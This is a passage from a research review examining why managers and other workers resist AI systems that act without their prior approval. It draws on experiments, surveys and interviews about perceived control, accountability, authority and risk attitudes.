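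Whether better results outweigh lost control therefore depends on the size of the improvement. If every percentage point of return counts equally, the final say was worth about 4 to 6 points of return in the imagined investment. An 18-point gap outweighs that, but a 2-point gap would not. For dating, the final say was worth more than the full 20-point difference in accuracy. These conversions are rough because Schaap and colleagues tested only two levels of each benefit.

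In the real-money experiment, participants received £1 to invest. Those who had chosen an adviser could press one button to buy or another to abort, and everyone who invested ended up with £1.21. Control no longer had a significant effect, and Schaap and colleagues conclude that it is unimportant when real money is at stake. That conclusion is too strong, because they had planned their samples to detect medium-sized effects, and the effect of control over the algorithm in the first experiment was small. A second experiment of the same size would miss such an effect about a third of the time. People may also care more about who moves their money when the sum is larger than £1.

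Taking away participants' final say lowered scores for the human expert about as much as for the algorithm. In the dating experiment, the algorithm's score fell by 1.70 points and the human's by 1.69. In the imagined investment, they fell by 0.50 and 0.67. Participants apparently disliked handing over the decision, whoever received it. Gieselmann and colleagues' vignettes described only AI tools, so the managers might have reacted just as badly to a new colleague who paid invoices without asking. If so, the drop would mostly reflect a reaction to delegation in general rather than to AI.

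An earlier set of experiments by the same researchers, published in *AI & Society*, supports the same conclusion. According to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), more than 1,000 participants judged scenarios about online dating and shares. They chose the algorithm far more often when it offered better odds. They also accepted it more readily if they would see its choices before it invested the money. Schaap told AIhub that for many people this is "yet another cost-benefit analysis".

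These experiments provide the best evidence that the final say itself affects acceptance, because the researchers assigned it at random and stated the expected results separately. But they don't show that perceived control was the reason. Schaap and colleagues found that 95% of participants correctly recalled how much control the expert left them, but they didn't ask how much control participants felt they had. Participants also had to choose one of two options, so the scores show which option they preferred but not whether they would accept either.

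The participants also weren't managers. They were investing their own money or choosing their own dates, whereas a finance manager pays suppliers with the company's money. If managers' choices depend on the type of decision in the same way, control might matter less to them in finance, where success is easy to define, than in hiring. Gieselmann and colleagues found lower acceptance in HR, which fits, but we would need to know whether the drop at the decision-making boundary is also larger there.

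### Paying for the right to decide

Economists use the control premium to measure how much people value control for its own sake. It is the expected payoff a person gives up to decide for themselves. Suppose the finance manager's bonus depends on how many payments are correct. She expects €500 if the software decides alone and €450 if she approves each payment, perhaps because she sometimes stops correct ones. If she keeps the approval step anyway, her control premium is at least €50.

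The calculation works only if she knows these figures. A manager who wrongly believes that she outperforms the software would also keep the approval step, but she would be trying to earn more. An observer who sees only her choice cannot distinguish overconfidence from a control premium. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) and Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found that people do value making decisions for its own sake.

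The control premium makes it plausible that managers would resist a system they considered accurate, but it doesn't show how strongly, because it concerns a person's own payoff. When a manager refuses to automate invoices, the company bears most of the cost, so she may be freer to act on a preference for making decisions herself than someone who bears the cost personally. Her company may also give her other reasons to keep the decision, such as the blame she would face for a wrong payment.

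*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of people negotiating with AI help, uses the term more loosely. Participants could prefer an AI adviser, which left the negotiating decisions to them, or an AI delegate, which made those decisions for them. Although the delegate would be the natural choice for saving effort, those who preferred the adviser spoke of staying in control. One said, "I still have full control". The researchers suggest that people's need for a sense of autonomy may outweigh economic gains.

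They present this as an interpretation made after seeing the results, and they recommend measuring it in future. Participants who rejected the AI outright said instead that they didn't trust "AI bots". They may have expected a bad deal from the delegate, which is a belief about the AI's performance. The study didn't measure what result each participant expected, so the preference for an adviser could come from distrust as much as from a control premium.

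The survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* links preferences for automation to several such motives. Respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the AI more or expected it to save them money, and less if they worried about losing personal fulfilment. Fulfilment is separate from accuracy and control, since a person can enjoy planning a trip without minding who has the final say. These are correlations among ordinary Americans, but the same mix of motives could explain a manager's reluctance.

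Managers probably also differ in how much they value control. Magno Queiroz, an information systems researcher at Florida Atlantic University (FAU), says in FAU's *New Research Identifies Ideal AI System Types for Managers* that some managers are more willing to delegate than others, and that this affects how they invest in AI that acts and learns by itself. The paper he describes is conceptual, so it offers a hypothesis to test. An average drop in acceptance could come mostly from a few managers who care a great deal about approving decisions, while many others hardly care.

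### Separating lost control from expected error

To tell whether managers react to lost control or to the mistakes they expect, an experiment has to change one and hold the other constant. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) does part of this with 116 people playing a game alongside an AI partner. Players could adjust the settings of some partners, while other partners had fixed or hidden settings. The comparison held objective performance constant, so better play could not explain a preference for the adjustable partner.

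Players strongly preferred partners they could control to those with hidden settings, and rated them as more predictable, more effective and more enjoyable. The effectiveness rating complicates such a test. If having control makes people think a partner performs better, managers who are told that two systems make equally many mistakes may not believe it. Researchers would have to ask them how many mistakes they expect.

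The experiment could vary who approves payments made by invoice software. Some managers would read that they approve each payment themselves, others that a colleague in the same department does, and the rest that nobody does. A colleague's approval catches mistakes without giving the manager personal control, so the two explanations predict different reactions to it.

| Who approves | Acceptance if managers care only about errors | Acceptance if managers care only about their own control |
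|---|---|---|
| The manager | high | high |
| A colleague | high | low |
| Nobody | low | low |

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares direct control of an AI system with control by a third party, for AI advice in hiring decisions. The study measures how people use the advice, so a test of acceptance would need a system that carries out its own decisions.

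Half of the managers in each group would also read that independent auditors had found the same share of wrong payments, say 4 in 1,000, under all three arrangements. If acceptance no longer drops when nobody approves the decisions first, the managers were worried about mistakes. If it drops as much as before, expected error is not the explanation, provided that the managers believed the figure. If it drops by a smaller amount, the difference would show how much of the original drop came from expected error and how much from something else.

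The researchers would then measure perceived control with one question about the managers' capacity beliefs and another about their strategy beliefs. The managers would answer both before rating the risk and saying how much they would invest.

To avoid relying on mediation statistics, the experiment needs another group of managers who keep the approval step but feel less control. They could read that the software overrides one in five of their objections, but that the final share of wrong payments is still 4 in 1,000. If their acceptance falls, perceived control must matter apart from both the approval step and the errors, unless they think that software which ignores its managers is badly made. The researchers would therefore also have to ask them about the software's quality.

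Researchers can also separate the effects of mistakes and overstepping after the software has acted. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a small study of Virginia Tech students who were new to AI agents, examines whether people are dissatisfied with an agent because its output contains errors or because it goes beyond what they authorised. Researchers could ask managers to judge a payment that the software made without permission but for exactly the right amount. Managers who still objected could not be objecting to the result.

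Real money would make the answers more convincing. Each manager could start with €20 and lose €1 for every wrong payment in a batch. The software would make one wrong payment on average whether or not she approved the payments, so she would expect to keep €19 either way. If she paid €2 to keep the approval step, that would be her control premium, about a tenth of what she expected to earn.

Such an experiment would have to compare two drops, which takes four groups. Detecting that the same-errors information shrinks the drop by a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 2,000 managers, roughly as many as took part in all four of Gieselmann and colleagues' experiments together. Adding the groups with a colleague's approval or an overridden veto would require more managers.

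## How does the AI system's task function change the control people feel and want?

The experiment described above changes only who approves a payment, but companies rarely automate approval alone. By the time software no longer needs the finance manager's signature, it has often been reading invoices, scoring them for fraud and proposing payments for months, and each of these functions may already have reduced her control.

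Managers are less accepting of AI that implements decisions without prior approval. They may most want to keep control of implementation, or they may object to losing control of selection, since such a system does both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to automate information gathering, analysis, selection and implementation one at a time and measure perceived control after each step. Nobody seems to have done this with managers. The evidence comes from a survey of software developers, managers' accounts of how they share decisions with AI, and experiments in which people still make the final choice.

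The feeling of control may not change in the same way as acceptance. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), people pumped up virtual balloons that could burst, under low, medium or high automation. Their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, fell with each increase in automation, averaging 4.10 under medium automation and 3.77 under high. So a manager may feel gradually less in control as software takes over more functions, but not object until the approval step is removed.

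### How much developers would hand over

Choudhuri and colleagues adapted their five-level scale to find out how much autonomy software developers would allow AI in their work. They e-mailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 replies. Developers chose two or three areas of their work and rated the tasks in each on importance, how much they identified with them, how accountable they felt for them and how demanding they were. They then wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle.

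After removing incomplete, careless and empty replies, the researchers had 1,535 answers about particular tasks from 448 developers. Three language models from different companies used fixed rules to classify each answer by the highest level of autonomy the developer seemed willing to tolerate, with the majority deciding. Two researchers also classified the answers of 67 developers by hand and agreed closely with the models (kappa of 0.92 and 0.95, where 1 means perfect agreement).

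The median answer was the consensual level, where AI acts only with the developer's approval, and 74% of answers were at that level or below. Another 10% left the developer with only a veto, and 16% accepted full automation.

If people give up control a little at a time, it is surprising that full automation (16%) was more popular than a veto (10%). Perhaps developers who no longer want to approve something don't want to watch it either. The written answers may also have been too short to separate the two levels reliably. In the quoted part of one answer that the researchers classified as full automation, the developer wrote only that there is too much coding to want to keep doing it oneself, and mentioned neither approval nor a veto. The split between 74% and 26% is probably more reliable than the split between 10% and 16%, though 74% may be slightly too high because about 8% of answers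 fell between two levels and the researchers assigned them to the lower one.

The kind of work made a large difference. The median was the consensual level for writing code, testing, and running the company's technical systems. The median was decision support, where AI only suggests, for design and planning and for meta-work (mentoring, communication, learning and documentation).

Choudhuri and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 0.42 times as large for design and planning as for writing code, and 0.33 times as large for meta-work. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a developer with a 26% chance of giving up approval over a coding task would have about a 10% chance of doing so for meta-work.

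For testing and risk work, the odds were 1.67 times as large as for writing code. The researchers think developers worried less here because checking is already part of the job. However, in the raw data, 26% of testing answers were above the consensual level, the same share as for all work together, so part of the difference comes from the model's adjustments for who answered and how they rated their tasks. Running technical systems did not differ significantly from writing code.

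The developers' written answers give some idea of which functions they wanted to keep, which the scale can't show. In testing, they would let AI write the tests and run the security scans, but they wanted to approve code reviews and choose which tests to use. In meta-work, many kept mentoring entirely to themselves and let AI draft documentation for their approval. In both cases, the developers were more willing to let AI produce work than make judgements.

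### Two boundaries, different reasons

The researchers also modelled the action boundary and the decision-making boundary separately. The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary change when a rating is one standard deviation higher. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no effect.

| Higher rating of | Letting AI do the work, subject to approval | Making approval optional |
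|---|---|---|
| Accountability for the task | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identification with the task | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| Demands of the task | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |
| Importance of the task | 0.95 (0.79–1.13) | 1.05 (0.87–1.27) |
| Own experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00–1.61) | 1.29 (1.01–1.65) |
| Own tolerance for risk | 1.40 (1.00–1.96) | 1.46 (1.03–2.07) |

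Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even subject to approval. Someone with a 60% chance of allowing it would have a 55% chance if they felt one standard deviation more accountable. Approving work means vouching for it, and one developer wrote that approval "puts my name on it". An accountable person may therefore rather do the work than vouch for work done by someone else or by AI, even though the approval step is supposed to protect them.

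At the decision-making boundary, a developer with a 26% chance of making approval optional would have a 22% chance for a task they identified with more strongly and a 30% chance for a more demanding one. Approvals take time, so a developer with too much to do may want to avoid the approvals as well as the work. Managers with hundreds of invoices to sign may feel the same way.

Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that the two boundaries depend on different judgements. The table supports this less firmly than it might seem, because an effect that is significant at only one boundary may still be about the same size at both. For accountability, the 0.82 found at the action boundary is well within the range at the decision-making boundary. Demands show the clearest contrast, with almost no effect at the action boundary, but their two ranges still overlap.

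Developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy overall, and had significantly higher odds of making approval optional. Neither years of building software nor enthusiasm for new technology made a significant difference. Together, the kind of work and all the ratings explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%. Two developers facing the same task therefore often accepted different levels of autonomy, for reasons the survey mostly did not capture.

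These are correlations from a single survey. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, but people who are comfortable with AI also use it more. A developer may also come to identify with the tasks that AI has not yet taken over. All 448 developers worked for a company that builds and promotes AI tools and were willing to write out their opinions, unlike another 412 respondents.

The developers were also describing their own work. A developer who lets AI write a test still uses the test, whereas a manager who buys invoice software changes a clerk's job. Product managers, who decide what a software team should build, are somewhat closer to the managers in the vignette experiments. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) studied how product managers choose which tasks to delegate. According to Choudhuri and colleagues'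 summary, product managers were less willing to delegate work that they identified with or felt accountable for.

### Which parts of a decision managers keep

Senior managers describe a similar division. For *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis invited 1,256 top managers at large Italian companies to answer ten open questions by e-mail and received usable answers from 122. They call these written answers interviews. Almost 88% of the managers described their experience with AI as advanced. The researchers then discussed the results with a group of five academics and a group of five senior managers.

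They divide a decision into framing the problem, evaluating the options, committing to one and carrying it out. These phases roughly match the four functions, except that framing includes choosing what the decision is about and which data count, as well as gathering information.

The managers kept control differently in each phase of a decision. When framing a problem, they restricted the data that the AI received, and one said that the company deliberately withheld some areas of knowledge. When evaluating, they compared the AI's output with earlier results and expert opinion. When committing, they insisted that people make the choice, and some left the AI out of the final discussion. One manager explained that autonomy depended more on understanding why you agree with the AI's advice than on rejecting it. When enacting the decision, they let the AI act alone if the situation was predictable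 and they could reverse the result, though one said that this happened "only within a sandbox we control".

This helps to explain the drop at implementation in the vignette experiments. In these accounts, managers gave the AI the most freedom in the enacting phase, because a person had already made the decision or set the limits. They would have guarded that phase most closely if they had wanted above all to keep control of implementation. The finance manager who approves invoices and lets a program send the money is in the same position. Managers seem to be put off by software that implements a choice nobody has approved.

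But these accounts don't settle the question. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis left out fully autonomous control systems, so their study doesn't show how managers react to losing the power of approval altogether. Roughly nine in ten of the managers they invited did not take part. Those who did were describing their own authority, and few executives will write that AI runs their department. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis themselves warn of "symbolic autonomy", in which managers defend their control more loudly as their actual influence shrinks. They did not measure managers' claimed or actual control.

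In small companies, one person often does the framing, evaluating and enacting. Schatz and Blaschke (2026), in *Manager-AI Agency Dyads in Skilled Crafts*, studied 16 small and medium-sized craft businesses in Germany whose managers used generative AI, which produces text and other content. They found three patterns: in "execution", AI helps carry out tasks; in "sparring", it extends the manager's own reasoning; and in "representation", it helps the manager communicate on a larger scale.

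Representation fits awkwardly into the four functions. A letter to a customer contains information, but sending it is also an action, and a company can't easily take back a promise once the customer has read it. A manager who regards the AI as a writing aid could cross the decision-making boundary by letting it send the letters. Schatz and Blaschke found that the managers turned to AI under resource constraints, much as the developers gave up approval more readily when the work was demanding. Sixteen cases can show that the patterns exist but not how common they are, and the study examined what managers delegated, not how much control they felt.

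The control people want also depends on what the AI does. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, a few of them managers. Doctors whose software suggested diagnoses made the final decision themselves and wanted help checking the suggestions. In banks, the software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain the outcome to customers. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies followed medical events or natural disasters. They believed the software had missed something important, but they had few ways to add this context or change the result. People whose software scheduled their shifts wanted to challenge the pattern of assignments over time, such as why the same colleague always worked at the bar.

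An approval step would address the branch managers' complaint most directly, because the software had taken over the selection. It would do little for the shift workers, because each assignment might look reasonable by itself, and someone approving them one by one could easily miss the pattern.

### Losing control while still deciding

People can lose control even when they make the final choice, if the AI has narrowed the options first. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), participants supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten videos of about 40 seconds, each ending in an emergency such as strong wind or a low battery. After each one, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

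Some participants could choose any of the six actions. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. The action that would save the drone always stayed available until the last round, when every action ended in a crash. After the first, fifth, ninth and tenth rounds, participants rated their autonomy from 1 to 7 on two statements, one about feeling too restricted to make their own decisions and one about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes.

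The researchers analysed the answers of 274 people. Their statistical model gives the following average ratings for perceived autonomy.

| Actions left to choose from | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 |

At first, participants with a single available action felt only slightly less autonomous than the rest. By the fifth round, the gap was 0.7 to 1 point, and it then stayed at about 0.6 to 0.9 points. They also found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six actions did, and this gap widened too. Motivation did not differ significantly between the groups, though Faas and colleagues point out that people spent only about ten minutes interacting with the system.

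The drone supervisors with this restriction had the best results, because the only action they could choose was always the right one. Expected mistakes may explain managers' lower acceptance, but they can't explain why these supervisors felt less autonomous, because the restriction prevented mistakes. Faas and colleagues measured how participants felt about the task, not whether they accepted the system, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have refused to use it.

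The single available action was formally an approval step, since the AI proposed an action and the person had to click on it. But if the person declined, the drone crashed. A finance manager usually has a better alternative, because she can hold a doubtful payment while someone calls the supplier. If every held payment led to a penalty and an angry phone call, her approval would be much more like the drone supervisor's.

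Two available actions were enough to restore the feeling of autonomy, and Faas and colleagues found no significant difference between two, four and six. A company could therefore remove poor options without making its staff feel powerless, as long as it leaves them some choice. The researchers also warn that a company could offer a pseudo-choice between two options that hardly differ, and people might feel autonomous while having almost no influence. The experiment was online and its participants had probably never flown a drone, so it can't show how long a pseudo-choice would fool experienced managers.

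Autonomy and perceived control also differ slightly. *Choice freedom*, a paper on consumers, describes autonomy as the feeling that a choice is one's own, even if its outcome is unknown, and personal control as the feeling that choosing will produce the outcome one wants. A game-show contestant who picks one of several doors may have plenty of autonomy and no control over the prize. The drone supervisors with one available action may have had little autonomy but a reliable way to save the drone. Faas and colleagues' statement about preventing crashes concerns both, so their ratings are better evidence of lost autonomy than of lost control in Skinner's sense.

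Most workplace software recommends one option and leaves the others available, but the organisation then makes the recommendation the default. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI's recommendation had become the team's starting point and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The director could still choose any applicant, but now needed an argument to disagree with the software. On the five-level scale this is decision support, the level at which people supposedly give up the least control.

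The way an AI justifies its recommendation can affect how autonomous people feel. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organisational decisions with AI recommendations that came with either detailed reasons or very little explanation. Those who read the detailed reasons rated their autonomy at 3.73 on average, against 3.84 for the others. The gap is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it reversed among students who were more open to new experiences. One possible reason for the gap is that detailed arguments leave people with less to work out for themselves. Yet the finance manager may need those arguments to tell a doubtful payment from a sound one, so explanations could make her check more effective while making the decision feel less like hers.

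### Who asks the questions, and when

The Italian managers also worried about losing control at the start of a decision, before there were any options to compare. A small experiment on formal e-mails provides some support for this. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to e-mails without AI, by writing their own instructions to an AI, or by answering questions that the AI had generated. They felt significantly less agency and control when they answered the AI's questions than with either of the other methods. Both AI methods helped people reply, but when the AI generated the questions, it chose what to ask, which is a form of framing. The reported statistics imply only about a dozen participants, each of whom tried all three methods, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

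People who no longer select the decision may try to regain influence through another function. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers who mainly entered data into an AI system and told applicants its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to influence the outcome. The bank had formally automated selection and left the officers to gather information, but these officers were again making some of the decisions in practice. Their manipulation also made the system's analysis less reliable and left the bank with misleading records.

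Choosing when to see the AI's analysis may also help people feel in control. In an experiment by De Vreede and colleagues, as Faas and colleagues describe it, people whose AI support was always available felt less autonomous than people who could choose whether to reveal it for each decision. But those with constant support performed better, probably because they made more use of mostly accurate advice.

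An earlier hiring experiment mainly tested the timing of a computer's analysis, keeping the analysis the same and leaving the final choice to participants. In *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) asked 122 people in Germany, 71% of them students, to act as hiring managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants chose one of six applicants for a sales job and could listen to a recording of about a minute from each. One group saw a computer's ranking of the applicants before starting. Another group made a first choice, then saw the ranking and could change it. A third group received no ranking.

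Those who saw the ranking after making a first choice were more satisfied with their decisions than those who saw it first or not at all, by about half a standard deviation. Their confidence in their ability to select staff also grew more over the five rounds, from 4.61 to 5.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.44 to 4.78 for those who saw the ranking first and 4.62 to 5.07 for those who had none. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who had already assessed the applicants felt that they had done the whole task themselves and treated the ranking as feedback. People who saw it first may have felt that they were only confirming the computer's answer.

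The experiment did not measure autonomy or perceived control, so this explanation remains a guess. The researchers had expected people who saw the ranking first to feel less responsible for their decisions, but the groups did not differ significantly. The gains may also have another explanation. The task was easy, the ranking was always right, and it matched the participant's first choice in 84% of cases. People might feel more competent after seeing their choices confirmed several times in a row, and a ranking that often contradicted them could have had the opposite effect. A hiring manager who has to assess every applicant before seeing the ranking also saves no time on the longest part of the job.

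## What other reasons do managers have for keeping the decision?

A finance manager may insist on approving payments even if she doesn't mind feeling less in control. She may have to answer for the outcome, or worry about her position and her staff's jobs. She may dislike taking risks with the company's money, or think the law requires her signature. Any of these reasons could lower acceptance of an AI system that acts alone, but some would also lower acceptance of a system that still needs her approval.

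### Answering for a decision the software made

Suppose the invoice software pays €40,000 to a fraudster overnight without the manager's approval. When the finance director asks her to explain, she has to justify a decision she didn't make and couldn't have stopped. If she had approved the payment herself, she could at least say what she checked.

In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, Grote, Parker and Crowston say that people have control over a system when they can influence it, understand what it is doing and predict what it will do. Accountable people may have to answer to an employer, a regulator or a court. Control enables people to get good results, and accountability motivates them to use their control in the interests of others. The risks grow when one person is accountable for results she can't affect, while someone else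 affects them and is accountable to nobody.

Grote and colleagues argue that whoever has control should be accountable. If the software is simple and transparent, its users can be accountable for the results, provided they can correct it without being punished. If it is too complex for them, its developers should be accountable. The developers can still limit what it does, for instance by stopping it from learning further once it is accurate enough, or by restricting a face recognition system to well-lit photos. If senior managers push developers beyond what the developers can control, the senior managers should be accountable.

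A company could test whether accountability is the finance manager's main worry by removing the approval step and telling her that the chief financial officer now answers for wrong payments. If it is, she should accept the software more readily, even though the change in accountability gives her no more control. Accountability is only partly a separate explanation from perceived control, because losing control may be what makes accountability unpleasant, even for someone who doesn't value control itself.

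In the theory, though, approval is only part of the issue. Grote and colleagues grade systems by how far they adapt by themselves, which is separate from whether anyone has to approve their decisions. A program with fixed rules could pay invoices without approval and still be easy to predict. A manager who signs off the output of a system she doesn't understand is already accountable for it without having much control. This fits the survey of software developers, in which those who felt more accountable were less willing to let AI do the work, even when they could approve it.

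A manager can't count on the AI to take the blame either. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, had about 1,800 people judge mistakes by two-member lending teams at a bank, such as discrimination against applicants. Nothing in the scenarios showed which member had caused the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even if they imagined themselves as that human member. The difference seemed to be explained by participants seeing the AI as less autonomous, but not by their views of its mental abilities.

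In those scenarios the AI and the human worked jointly. If people blame the AI less because it seems to lack autonomy, they might blame it more, and the manager less, once it visibly decides alone. Removing the manager's approval step would then also reduce her accountability.

Some people even use AI to avoid responsibility. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, which she ran with the economist Nora Szech. Participants chose whether the researchers would donate $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Instead of choosing, some could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Those who did so never learned which charity got the money.

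| Participants and donation | Handed the decision to a person | Handed the decision to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donation | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| German and US public, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| German and US public, hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

In the second experiment, real consequences (the researchers would pay the donation for one participant in ten) made people more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Those who delegated rated their own responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale, and those who delegated to an AI rated it a further 0.24 points lower.

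Hüholt concludes that AI makes it easier to offload responsibility, partly because people can persuade themselves that it will choose well. In the student experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, while 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the 27 people who delegated to a person, 4% gave the first reason and 44% the second. Confidence in the AI's decision may be sincere or an excuse, so these answers don't settle whether people were offloading responsibility. The lower responsibility ratings don't settle it either, because people who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to delegate.

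About 70% of the public sample decided for themselves, even with an AI available and a real donation at stake. Unlike managers, the participants would not have to justify the result to anyone. Delegating can feel like a relief if it also shifts the blame, but a manager who would still be blamed has good reason to keep the decision.

In an online experiment, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (*Managerial advice-taking*) found that sharing responsibility with an adviser mattered more to managers than making accurate decisions. Whether managers can share responsibility with software may depend on the company. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles in which HR and finance managers checked documents containing errors. Some read that the documents came from an AI tool, and others that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. Overall, the description made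 no significant difference. But in companies that already listed AI agents among their staff, managers who checked Alex-3's work held themselves less accountable and the AI more so. This is weaker evidence than an overall effect would be, because it comes from a subgroup. If it is right, accountability would be less of a reason to keep the decision in companies where people blame software for mistakes as they would a colleague.

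### Authority and jobs

A manager may also value the right to decide because it comes with her position. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the boss finds out, she chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, the boss approves the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests overlap enough. If the boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority over a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of the decisions. If the finance manager signs every payment but properly investigates only one in five, and the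 software has a proposal for every payment, the software has real authority over (1 − 0.2) × 1, or 80%, of the payments.

Software can gradually take over a manager's real authority as it gathers and analyses more of the information, but she keeps her formal authority until her approval is no longer required. If managers mainly cared about real authority, their acceptance should already fall when software starts to do the analysis. Gieselmann and colleagues found that acceptance fell when prior approval ended, which fits a concern for formal authority better.

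Aghion and Tirole also identified a drawback of keeping formal authority. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule them has less reason to look for good projects. This argument for delegation doesn't apply well to software, which analyses invoices just as thoroughly after a manager has overruled it. It may still apply to the people who configure the software.

Managers also have real authority over whether a company uses AI, because they run daily operations and control what executives hear about them. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, by Merritt, Dominski, Hoy and Lee, cites a case from football factories in Pakistan. Workers gave the owners false information about a cost-saving technology, and few factories adopted it despite its clear benefits.

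Merritt and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether concern about jobs makes managers resist AI. In November 2025, each of the 2,000 managers watched one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another summarised research on how it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then rated how likely they were to introduce, expand, slow or stop the use of AI in their teams, and said whether they would advocate more of it.

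The displacement video caused the fall of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in intended adoption and advocacy. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. More than 70% of the managers already had a positive view of AI, so the video had little room to improve it. Managers whose teams rarely used AI became more willing to advocate it after the productivity video, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

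Managers who watched the displacement video planned to use less AI, and their staffing intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations. If they had only wanted to cut costs, they might have planned for more AI and fewer staff. Lower expected benefits accounted for about 40% of the fall in intended adoption and higher perceived risks for another 30%. The researchers estimated these shares with a statistical decomposition because they didn't vary the beliefs separately. The video was about workers in general, so the managers may have been worried about their teams, their own jobs or the uncertainty.

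Merritt and colleagues found that managers with more decision authority were more in favour of adopting AI. If managers resisted AI to protect their authority, we would expect the opposite. But the finding is only a correlation, and managers with more authority may also have better software or more training.

The experiment's questions didn't say whether the AI would need approval, so they measured adoption of AI rather than acceptance of AI acting on its own. Fear of job losses can lower acceptance at every level of automation, but it would cause a sudden drop when prior approval is removed only for managers whose jobs consist largely of approving things.

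Keeping the decision can also protect a manager's job by letting her show her judgement. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a theoretical paper, models workers who use an algorithm while others judge their skill. If only highly skilled workers overrode it, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled. Less skilled workers would then start overriding it too, and their forecasts would often be less accurate than the algorithm's. A worker who never overrides the algorithm may also struggle to explain why the company needs them. A manager who loses the approval step therefore has a reason to want it back, even if her interventions make the results worse.

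Evaluators seem to penalise people for relying on AI. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored the profiles of 20 others and had a financial incentive to predict correctly how well each had done on a second job. They took off more points when someone had followed three additional AI recommendations than when someone had given one wrong answer, even though they had worked under such evaluations themselves.

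HR managers may also want discretion so that they can be lenient in performance reviews. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes how managers who can choose whether to use an algorithm's performance ratings tend to use the ones they like. Most managers avoid giving low ratings because they would have to justify them to an unhappy employee they still need to work with. Software that issued its own ratings would take away this freedom, though it might also give managers something else to blame for low ratings.

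### Attitude to risk

Two managers can expect the same number of mistakes from a system and still disagree about whether to buy it. Suppose that without prior approval there is a 1% chance each year that a fault sends out €400,000 in wrong payments, and that a clerk who would catch the fault costs €4,000 a year. The expected loss is also €4,000 a year (0.01 × €400,000). A manager who cares only about the average loss is indifferent to hiring the clerk, while a cautious one pays for the clerk as insurance against a large loss. She would probably accept a spending limit instead if it also stopped large losses.

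Magno Queiroz and two colleagues classify managers by such attitudes in their conceptual paper "Manager Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Investments". According to FAU, "projective" managers look to the future and like to experiment, "iterative" managers follow established routines, and "practical evaluative" managers focus on present needs. The paper suggests that future-oriented managers may be better off investing in AI that learns and adapts by itself. Risk-averse managers are likely to prefer predictable systems that leave them some control.

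The paper treats giving up control as part of the risk, so the two are hard to separate. Gieselmann and colleagues found that managers saw more risk in tools that acted without approval, but how risky a tool seems differs from how much risk a person tolerates. Researchers would have to measure tolerance separately, perhaps by having managers choose between a certain payment and a gamble, and check whether acceptance drops further among the cautious ones. Among the software developers, those who tolerated more risk also accepted more AI autonomy at both the action and decision-making boundaries. This is weak evidence for a general attitude to automation in which approval has no special role.

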